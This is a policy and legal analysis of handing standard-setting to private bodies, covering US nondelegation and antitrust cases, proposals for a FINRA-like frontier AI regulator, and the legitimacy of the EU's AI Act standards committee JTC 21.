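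HHS has a similar difficulty with the organisations that collect organs, each of which has a local monopoly. In September 2025 it announced the first decertification for poor performance since 1984, according to Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 it moved to decertify another, Network for Hope, over patient safety failures. The move could disrupt organ donation in Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia, according to Mukherjee's *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* (2026).

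A proposed Medicare rule would judge each local area by its results, so a new organisation could take over where the old one had done badly. Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model* warns that a hospital could then get a new partner with different procedures at short notice. Switching would again be disruptive, this time for hospitals that had no part in the decision.

The change from the NQF to Battelle in 2023 was much easier. The law did not tie the work to the NQF, the committee members were mostly volunteers whom a new contractor could recruit, and a month's pause would have delayed only some paperwork. The NQF also survived and later became an affiliate of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

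A contractor can do good work and still lose to a better bid, so replacing the NQF was not necessarily a punishment. But Battelle brought its own committee structure and a higher voting threshold, so the choice of contractor changed how hard it was for a measure to win endorsement. Officials who choose between bidders may be making policy without saying so, and the public has less chance to comment on a choice of contractor than on a regulation.

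### Who pays

A body's source of income also affects whom it has to please. Voluntary dues make it depend on its largest members, who can threaten to leave. Annual appropriations make it depend on legislators, who can cut the funding of a body that annoys them or neglect one that nobody has complained about. The uneven transfers for the quality work show how uncertain appropriations can be.

Compulsory fees weaken both kinds of pressure. A hospital can't keep its patients on the kidney waiting list without paying the fee to list them, and a publicly traded company can't stop paying for accounting standards because it dislikes the latest one. Payers can still lobby over the size of the fee, so it matters who sets it. If the government approves the fee, the body has to justify its spending to someone other than its members. The drawback of compulsory fees is that they protect the body's income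 even when it does its job badly.

Payment is most dangerous when the payer can choose between suppliers, as with the credit-rating agencies. Mendelson sees the same problem in private food inspectors, who compete for the business of the companies they inspect. A body that writes the only standard in its field faces less of this risk, unless companies can take their money and experts to a rival.

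Mashaw doubts that any design can satisfy everyone. Following the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, he argues that people want public institutions to be effective, responsive to the public and faithful to the rule of law, and that strengthening one of these qualities usually weakens at least one of the others. His example is the Federal Reserve, which can steady the economy only if politicians have little control over it. Similarly, a standards body with guaranteed income could more easily resist pressure from companies, but it could also more easily ignore legitimate complaints.

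### What outsiders can see

Journalists, researchers and patients can act as independent checks only if they can find out what the body is doing. Three federal laws give them much of their access to government decisions. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise agencies to have balanced membership and generally to meet in public. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to invite comments on most proposed rules and lets people challenge final rules in court.

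These laws apply only when an agency is involved, so they usually do not cover a private body. Mendelson cites a 2005 ruling on an association of industrial hygienists. The federal workplace regulator had in practice adopted the association's exposure limits for chemicals, but the court refused to treat the association as an agency or to apply the advisory committee law to its meetings. Mendelson also cites the law professor Jon Michaels, who argues that agencies sometimes use private organisations to avoid their own legal duties.

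FOIA still covers records that the contractor has given to the agency, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. It doesn't cover early drafts and internal emails that never left the contractor's office. A statute or contract can fill some of the gap, as the quality statute does by requiring open work and public comment. But Mendelson notes Mashaw's warning that making contractors behave just like officials could be self-defeating. If every public-law duty applied to the body and it worked as slowly as an agency, the government might as well do the job itself.

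### Rules that cost money to read

Anyone can read the Code of Federal Regulations online for free, but many of its provisions require people to follow private documents that are for sale. Mendelson (2015), in *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, counts nearly 9,500 references to outside documents, many of them privately written standards. The safety standard for infant slings cost $51.60, and pipeline standards cost about $150 each. Reading a standard for free often meant going to a reading room in Washington. Some standards bodies had begun to let people view these documents online, but they reserved the right to withdraw access and required readers to waive certain rights or even agree to cover the body's legal costs.

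People other than the companies that must comply also need to read the standards. A parent may want to know what "meets federal standards" means before buying a sling, and someone who lives near a pipeline may decide that the standard is too weak even if the operator follows it. Neither can comment usefully on a proposed rule without reading the standard it incorporates. FOIA requires material incorporated by reference to be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", and Mendelson argues that these people belong to that class. When the Office of the Federal Register revised its rules in 2014, it only required agencies to discuss what they had done to provide access.

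Standards bodies have a real argument for charging for their standards, because sales help pay for the drafting, and an agency that had to write the standards itself would need money and experts. The federal pipeline regulator discovered how much it depended on one such body when Congress required free online access to the standards the regulator used. These included the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and the regulator and the society could not agree on free access. After decades of relying on the code, the regulator had neither the expertise nor the money to replace it. The society's copyright gave it the same kind of hold over the regulator that a contractor has over an agency when it owns the software the agency uses.

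In 2023 a federal appeals court weakened standards bodies' control over access to their standards. It ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that a nonprofit could post standards that had been incorporated into law, for free and non-commercial use, without infringing copyright. The ruling protects people who share copies, but it doesn't oblige the standards body or the agency to publish anything. A government that pays for a standard can instead require free publication in the contract and cover the sales income the body would lose.

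## Legal limits on handing rule-making to a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law, a private body may not exercise regulatory power unless a government agency keeps the final say. Antitrust law adds a separate limit, because a standards committee often brings competitors together to agree on how they will do business.

### The argument, premise by premise

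The constitutional argument runs as follows:

1. Regulatory power belongs to the government.
2. A private body is not part of the government.
3. Advising or proposing is not an exercise of regulatory power, provided that an agency decides what becomes of the proposal.
4. A private body may therefore advise or propose rules, but an agency must decide.

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a horse-racing case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, Chief Judge Sutton reasoned that if the branches of government can't trade these powers among themselves, they can't hand them unchecked to a private organisation, whose directors nobody elects and Congress can't impeach.

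Disputes are usually about whether the private body is exercising regulatory power. *A Bar Too High* (Killion, 2023) analysed a proposed rule that would have required the government's largest contractors to have a private climate group validate their targets for cutting emissions. A court could see the group as an expert helping the contracting officer, especially since nobody has a right to a government contract. Or it could decide that the group was setting the real standard, because the officer would have to presume that a company without validation was ineligible. In 2022, three Supreme Court Justices leaned towards the second view in a dispute over a private group's actuarial standards, which had cost states hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule that federal agencies may buy only AI models that meet a private body's standard would therefore carry less legal risk than a rule for every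 developer, but it would still carry some.

Killion also distinguishes adopting an existing private standard from letting a private body set the standard. An agency that adopts the 2026 edition of an AI test knows what it is requiring, but if it requires whatever edition is current, the private body can change developers' duties by revising its own document.

A body that is called private can still legally be part of the government. Courts apply a test from *Lebron*, a 1995 case about the passenger railway Amtrak. A corporation counts as governmental if the government created it by a special law, to further governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Judge Duncan (2026) applied this test in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. He found the Horseracing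 Integrity and Safety Authority private because its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress gave it a role, and the government appoints none of its directors.

### From coal prices to horseshoes

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners in a region set maximum hours and minimum wages for everyone else there. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because the rule-makers might have interests opposed to those of the businesses that had to follow the rules.

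Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers on the boards presumably still wanted high prices, so the law survived because the agency had power over their proposals.

In 2020 Congress empowered the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in November 2022, and Congress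 soon gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

The challengers argued that the Authority was still in charge, because it wrote the first draft and the FTC had to approve any consistent proposal. Duncan answered that the problem had always been the agency's inability to second-guess the rules, not who drafted them. The FTC can now write the rules it checks each proposal against, so its review also covers policy. *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making provisions have upheld them.

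The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private company produces the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate each carrier's share. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the FCC kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*).

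As Duncan summarises the decision, the Court relied on four facts: the FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget; the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic"; it had to follow the FCC's directives; and the FCC could review its work afresh. Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025) notes that Justice Jackson, who wrote separately, doubted whether the private nondelegation doctrine was viable.

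The ruling confirmed that the private body must be subordinate to an agency, but the case was easy because the body's work was arithmetic. A committee that decides how well a model may do on a hacking test before its developer has to hold it back would be making policy. The horse-racing cases are a better guide, because the Authority also makes policy. The FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, but Duncan thought this mattered less than the FTC's final say over every rule.

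### Why enforcement is riskier than rule-writing

A private body that investigates and punishes people is more vulnerable to legal challenge than one that only writes rules. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA, the private regulator of securities brokers, probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any government official reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only this kind of expulsion, so FINRA kept its other powers.

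The Fifth Circuit has gone further with horse racing. In June 2026 it struck down all the Authority's enforcement powers, even though the FTC can review and reverse its penalties. The Authority can open an investigation, search a stable, bring charges and impose a fine without asking the FTC, and the penalty normally applies during an appeal. In one case, the Authority's investigators searched the trailer of a vet who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance there, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. Duncan compares the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers while the police review the fines afterwards, and most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

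The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC has the final say on enforcement too, because it can review every penalty afresh and write rules that restrict the Authority's investigations. The challengers had attacked the statute as written, not a particular use of it, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The possibility of such FTC rules was enough to defeat their challenge. Duncan replied that Congress had given the Authority the power to investigate and sue, and that an agency can't use regulations to reassign powers Congress has assigned by statute.

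The courts disagree about whether an agency's unused power counts as control, and the Supreme Court may soon settle the question. In July 2026 FBT Gibbons reported that the losing states in the Sixth Circuit case had asked the Supreme Court to hear it and that the Authority planned its own petition. The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, and the Eighth Circuit, which had earlier agreed with the Sixth, had not yet ruled again. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, anyone designing a new body would be wise to write into the statute that an agency must authorise searches, charges and penalties in advance.

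### Two ways to supervise a private rule-maker

The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has less power over NERC, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific subject, and can then approve the proposal or send it back, but it can't write the standard itself. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FERC has no way to penalise NERC for an inadequate response.

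Suppose FERC wants power stations to prepare better for extreme cold, and NERC sends it a weak standard. FERC can keep returning the draft, but in the meantime the old standard stays in force, if there is one. The SEC, in the same position, could write the rule itself.

It is less certain whether FERC has enough power over NERC to satisfy the Constitution. The Fifth Circuit usually says that the agency must be able to "approve, disapprove, or modify" what the private body does, which could mean all three powers or any one of them. NERC is probably safer than the Authority was in 2020, because the statute lets FERC reject a standard that it does not consider in the public interest, whereas the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. However, the Fifth Circuit also called the FTC's lack of general rule-making power the "key distinction" between the FTC and the SEC, and FERC lacks that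 power too.

For frontier AI, an agency's power to rewrite a private body's proposed standards matters most when no standard exists yet, because an agency that can only reject proposals can't end a deadlock.

The SEC also has more control over enforcement than the FTC. According to Duncan, the SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take away FINRA's power to enforce the rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the horse-racing body. Duncan did not rule on whether the SEC's powers make FINRA constitutional, since nobody in the case had asked him to.

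### When the agency approves everything

If HHS or the Commerce Department approved every proposal from a contracted body, that record by itself probably would not make the arrangement unlawful. The courts have mostly considered what powers the agency has, rather than how often it uses them. Under the FCC's rules, the company's figures count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, but the Supreme Court still found the FCC in control because it could review and revise them.

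Three features would change the answer. A statute might require the agency to approve rules it disagrees with, as the first horse-racing law did. The private body's rules might take effect before the agency has acted. Or the contract might prevent the agency from changing the text, for example by promising to adopt the contractor's standards unaltered. None of these features depends on whether the officials who approve a rule understand it, so an agency without any AI specialists could satisfy the doctrine by approving whatever the private body sent it.

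These limits posed little problem for the NQF, because it only gave advice. The OPTN's position is harder to judge. The Secretary of HHS reviews organ policies for consistency with the law, much as the FTC once reviewed horse-racing rules. But HHS also writes the regulation that those policies must meet, so it can change the test, as the FTC has been able to do since 2022.

A bigger difficulty is that OPTN policies take effect in the matching software without the Secretary's formal approval. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court stressed that the private company's projections had no legal "or, indeed, practical" effect until the FCC acted. HHS could reply that the policies are legally voluntary and that it can order the OPTN to revise them. None of the cases discussed here settles the question. A voluntary AI standard could raise the same problem if cloud companies refused to run models that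 failed it, but a court might well treat that refusal as a private business decision.

### The objection to a FINRA for AI

In 2026 several companies and officials proposed a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Morgan (2026) objects in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had made the same argument a few weeks earlier in a brief supporting a challenge to the SEC.

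Morgan's argument rests mainly on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones. The president can then remove these officers, so voters know whom to blame. FINRA examines firms, enforces federal securities law and writes regulations, but nobody there was appointed in any of these ways. He concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized", even if a mixture of government and industry would work well.

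Thomas thinks that, to avoid a nondelegation problem, the supervising agency must approve every new rule before it takes effect. He notes that some courts also seem to require that the agency be able to edit rules. His design would give it that power, along with authority to write its own rule if the industry body fails to produce an adequate one. The agency could also enforce the rules directly, because he expects exclusive enforcement by a private body to raise the same constitutional problem.

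This does not answer Morgan, because if FINRA's staff are federal officers in substance, letting the SEC edit their rules doesn't change how they got their jobs. Duncan gives a more direct reply. He rejected an Appointments Clause claim against the horse-racing body because a private organisation has no federal officers to appoint. The challenger warned that Congress could then avoid the clause by giving all executive power to a corporation. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this, because the corporation would have to act under an agency's control.

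That reply binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, and it depends on the body being private under the *Lebron* test. If Congress created the body by special law and the government chose most of its directors, Morgan's objection would apply in full. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2007 that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, even if the government doesn't employ them. The objection would be weakest against an existing nonprofit that works under contract, chooses its own directors and only proposes standards.

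Thomas's limits on editing could also create legal problems. He wants to confine the supervisor's edits to the subjects that Congress assigns to the industry body, and to require public comment and stated reasons. Texas challenged the amended horse-racing law, arguing that the FTC could make rules only for certain purposes. Texas lost because one of those purposes was to further the statute's aims generally, which left the FTC with broad power. Restrictions on the supervisor of an AI body would probably need to be about as loose.

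### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

Congress designed agencies such as the SEC, FTC and FERC to be partly independent of the president, who could dismiss their leaders only for specified reasons. *Trump v. Slaughter* arose from the dismissal of an FTC commissioner. According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of such agencies at will, so any agency that supervises a private AI standards body will be under political control. Thomas would therefore choose the supervising agency for its expertise and rely on the private body's board for independence.

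The decision changes less for contracted bodies than for FINRA and NERC. The president could always remove the Secretary of HHS and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI, so a body under contract with either department would not have had an independent supervisor even before the decision.

Together, though, the two doctrines give the president power over the standards of any such body. The nondelegation cases require an agency to have the final say, and *Slaughter* gives the president control over the agency. A president who wanted a particular AI model on the market could tell the agency to reject or rewrite a standard that blocked it. Procedural duties such as public comment and stated reasons would slow this down and give a court something to review, but they would not make the agency independent of the president.

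Thomas would let only the private board remove its members, which would insulate them from the president. But the supervising agency would then lack the power to remove them, one of the powers over FINRA that the Fifth Circuit found missing in horse racing. The agency's other powers might make up for that, but each added protection from the agency makes it harder to argue that the private body is subordinate to it.

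### Why rivals who agree on safety risk an antitrust case

*Carter Coal* was partly about competitors regulating one another. Antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, addresses the same danger even when the government has delegated nothing. Suppose four AI developers agree that none of them will release a model until it passes a joint safety test. Their customers get new models later, and a fifth company that can't afford the test may be shut out. The agreement also relieves each of the four of the pressure to release before the others, which may be good for safety, but antitrust law exists to preserve that kind of pressure.

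Good motives are not a complete defence. In 1978 an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would not let the engineers decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

Companies can also use standards committees to harm competitors. Sagers (2011), in *Standardization and Markets*, notes that at least a few members of a standards body usually have a financial stake in its work, and cites several cases in which this led to litigation. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive on a committee for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code helped produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's safety device was unsafe. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the National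 Electrical Code. The Supreme Court upheld liability in both cases. Similarly, a large AI developer might get its own testing software written into a standard, or persuade a committee that open models can never pass.

Most standard setting is lawful, because shared standards can make products safer and easier to compare, and courts normally weigh these benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking skill carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing not to release models above a certain score. Fair procedures also reduce the risk, and the 2004 law on standards developers gives some protection to a body with balanced membership. But the law's definition of a standards developer excludes the companies that take part, so an AI company does not gain the protection by sending an engineer to the committee.

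If the Commerce Department had the authority to set a release condition and did so after receiving a private body's advice, developers would be obeying a regulation rather than an agreement among themselves. The agency approval that the Constitution requires would therefore also reduce their antitrust risk. Approval wouldn't excuse everything that happened beforehand, though. In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies lost even though they argued that they had only been trying to influence a code that governments routinely adopt.

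In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading AI developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). The worry is that companies already at the frontier would use joint standards to keep others out.

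His suspicion is reasonable, but it counts more against a broad exemption than a narrow one. Congress could let developers share information about dangerous behaviour and agree on test methods, but keep them liable if they agreed on prices, release dates or who may enter the market. Some cooperation may not need an exemption. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models, and such testing need not restrict what either company sells.

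Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. An informal assurance from Ferguson would protect developers much less, because the Justice Department and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, and a start-up that failed the joint test would have a strong incentive to sue.

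## Legitimacy: who may decide what risk is acceptable

Suppose Congress sets up a panel of five engineers from AI companies to decide how well a model may do on a hacking test before its developer has to hold it back. The panel is probably lawful, and it is accountable, because the Commerce Department can rewrite any of its decisions and courts can hear complaints about them. But a woman whose local hospital shuts down after a cyberattack could ask why those five people got to decide how much risk she should bear. Her question is about the panel's legitimacy. A body is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its rules, even the ones they dislike.

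Legitimacy in this sense is different from popularity. Most people accept the electrical code only because they have never thought about it, and people sometimes reject rules they have good reason to accept.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from fair participation, in which the people a rule affects have a say in it, directly or through representatives. Throughput legitimacy comes from fair procedure, which means that the body works openly, answers objections and gives its reasons. Output legitimacy comes from good results, which means that the rule achieves what people want from it, with drawbacks they can accept.

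Organ allocation draws on all three sources of legitimacy: patients sit on the OPTN's board, the public comments on its policies, and people can judge its results by the numbers of transplants and of deaths on the waiting list. A patient who drops down the list under a new formula may still be angry, but the OPTN can give her reasons to accept the change. The three sources can conflict, for example when long consultations delay a policy that would save lives.

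A body that sets frontier AI standards to prevent rare catastrophes would find it hard to rely on its results for legitimacy, because ten years without a catastrophe could mean that its standards worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared. The public would have to judge it largely by who takes part and what procedure it follows.

### An argument against private safety standards

The case against letting a private body set safety standards can be put in four premises:

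1. A safety standard fixes how much risk is acceptable.
2. How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, not a technical finding.
3. Value judgements that bind the public need public authorisation.
4. A private body lacks that authorisation.

If all four are true, a private body has no business setting safety standards, however expert it is.

Premise 1 is false of many standards, because some only describe how to measure something and others tell a company how to organise its work. The first standard written to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, is about organising work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for quality management, covering governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. A company can document a system very well even if the system makes too many mistakes to be sold.

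But standards like these can affect how much risk people bear. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. If a measurement standard allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A committee that chooses between one attempt and ten partly determines which models look dangerous, even if somebody else sets the passing score. And if the law accepts good management as sufficient, the company decides how much risk remains. So premise 1 should be weakened to say that a safety standard fixes the acceptable risk, influences it, or leaves it to someone else.

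Premise 2 is easier to assess with a simple model. Let p be the probability that releasing an AI model leads to a serious attack, H the harm from that attack and B the benefit of release. On a plain cost-benefit view, release is acceptable if:

pH < B, or equivalently p < B/H

Testers can try to estimate p, but B/H depends on how people value the harm and the benefit. Two committee members might agree that p is 1 in 1,000. One thinks the attack would be 500 times as bad as the release is good, so she accepts any risk below 1 in 500 and votes for release. Her colleague thinks it would be 5,000 times as bad, so he votes against. Another year of testing might not settle their disagreement. The formula also leaves out who gets the benefit and who suffers the harm, which is another question of values.

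The best objection is that the facts often settle the matter. Both members would vote for release if p were 1 in a million, and neither would if it were 1 in 100. They disagree only when p is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. Experts can therefore make many safety decisions without anyone noticing the values involved. The objection is weaker for frontier AI, where an honest estimate of p could easily be uncertain enough to cover the whole disputed range.

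One objection to premise 3 is that people make value judgements on others' behalf all the time. An engineer, for example, decides a bridge's safety margin without a public vote. Another objection is that European standards are voluntary, and a company can show in another way that it complies with the law. But *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act, so many companies will probably use them. More importantly, only the company has the choice. A job applicant rejected by an AI system can't opt out of the standard that the system met.

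Premise 3 therefore holds if "public authorisation" can be general and given in advance. Premise 4 is then the weakest of the four, because a legislature can authorise a private body. Under the approach European law relies on, the legislature sets the goal itself and leaves only the means to the body, which then carries out the public's value judgement and doesn't need to make its own.

### How Europe separates goals from means

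Since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI standards so far concern what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models, which include frontier models, come under a separate part of the Act.

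In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards. It updated the request in June 2025. The request is not a contract, although the EU also gives the organisations grants. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's finished drafts go out for public comment, and the national bodies normally vote on them afterwards. The Commission then assesses each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. That triggers the presumption of compliance, but only for the parts of the law that the standard covers.

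The Commission monitors the drafting as well as approving the final text. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers without votes, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also considered whether companies could meet the Act's quality management rules by using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It decided that they could not, partly because the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage its commercial risks well under the standard's definition while neglecting the people its system might harm. In deciding against the standard, a public authority made a judgement about values.

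The separation works less well where the law states its goal vaguely. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify what level is acceptable. Two committees acting in good faith could write standards that satisfy this wording but protect people to different degrees. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the Act, but it says it is "not empowered to interfere" with the technical content of a standard that meets the Act's objectives. JTC 21 therefore decides how much protection people get within the range that the law allows. Its remit also extends beyond technical matters, since its work underpins EU "principles, and values", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

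The objection to premise 4 therefore succeeds only to the extent that the legislature has settled the goal. One way to tell whether drafters disagree about the means or the goal is to ask whether more data would end the disagreement. If they would still disagree with perfect data, they are arguing about the goal, and the question should go back to the Commission or the legislature.

### What the European courts have added

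The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in *Meroni* (1958). The authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market had let private bodies in Brussels run a scrap metal fund. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. American courts mainly consider whether an agency keeps the final say, but under *Meroni* it also matters how much the private body gets to decide. A committee could comfortably be left to work out how to test an AI system's accuracy, but it would be much harder to justify letting it decide how many wrongful rejections job applicants should put up with.

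In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court decided that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it could interpret them even though private organisations had written them. The Court also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of their drafting. The Commission responded by revising its template for standardisation requests and by listing standards in the Official Journal's legislation series rather than as communications.

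If standards are law, people need to be able to read them. Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit from the American copyright case, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court went further than the American ruling and held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission reads the judgment narrowly, arguing that it does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It also says that releasing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position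 on minutes or lists of participants.

The gap matters for fair procedure because someone who reads only the finished standard can see what the committee chose, but not which alternatives it rejected or who argued against them. None of the three judgments decides whether JTC 21 has more discretion than *Meroni* allows.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that the Ombudsman's inquiry began in September 2025 with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced" and said a few large companies dominated it. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name the clients they represent.

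However, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the Commission, the results show that more than half are from civil society organisations or public authorities, or are academics or independents.

Both descriptions could be true. An "independent" may be a consultant who works for AI companies, which is why the demand about clients matters. A minority from large companies may also do most of the drafting, as Updegrove's account of vendors suggests. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and its list of experts gives only the national body that appointed each one. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission receives a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have brought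 in different interests, but it can't easily verify the report without those affiliations.

Corporate Europe Observatory suggested rules modelled on those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a good reason to let people with conflicts take part, but they could do so with their employers disclosed. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

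### Whom interest groups represent

Publishing affiliations would show which organisation an expert comes from, but not whom that organisation speaks for. Seifter (2016), in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law*, argues that American law neglects this question. Most participation in government rule-making comes from interest groups, and the law generally treats it as public participation regardless of how the groups work internally. She calls these internal workings "second-order participation".

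Some groups give their members a strong voice and a real chance to leave in protest, while others have no members. Seifter finds that the most effective lobbyists tend to involve members least. Consulting members takes time, makes it harder to take a focused position and can get in the way of appealing to donors, so a group may gain influence partly by not consulting the people it speaks for.

This weakens two common defences of participation. A group without members can't reliably pass on what the public wants. Its claim to expertise may also be weaker than it looks if that expertise is knowledge of how certain people live and what worries them. Even a scientific study is easier to judge when readers know who paid for it. Seifter proposes modest reforms rather than excluding interest groups. Groups would mainly have to disclose how they govern themselves, and their members would have to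 actually participate where a procedure depends on the group being representative.

European law sets criteria for certain stakeholder organisations, which partly answers her question. Four of them follow JTC 21's work, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Their influence varies. The small business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and the trade union confederation, ETUC, chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation seems mostly to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions.

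The EU also pays for much of this. On average, it gives the consumer organisation €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. Public money makes a group less dependent on private donors, but it may also make the group reluctant to criticise the Commission.

Seifter's question would be awkward for a frontier AI committee. A "safety" organisation might have 10,000 members who vote on its positions, or it might be six researchers with one donor. The researchers may understand the models better, but they can't say what the public would accept. If they get a seat, it should be as experts, and the committee would still need someone to speak for the people who bear the risk.

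### Missed deadlines and a faster route

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and a second in August, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures they adopted that October to speed up the work. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026.

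The law firm CMS reported that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. They had reason to worry, because the experts who are already active are likely to come from organisations that can spare the staff, and a small group makes it harder for others to catch up. But delay also does harm, especially to companies that need to know how to comply and to people waiting for the law's protection.

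Under the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if, for example, the standards it requested miss their deadline. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to do so, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. This fallback supports the system's legitimacy only if the Commission could realistically use it. A dozen officials reviewing drafts is encouraging, but writing a full set of standards would take much more work.

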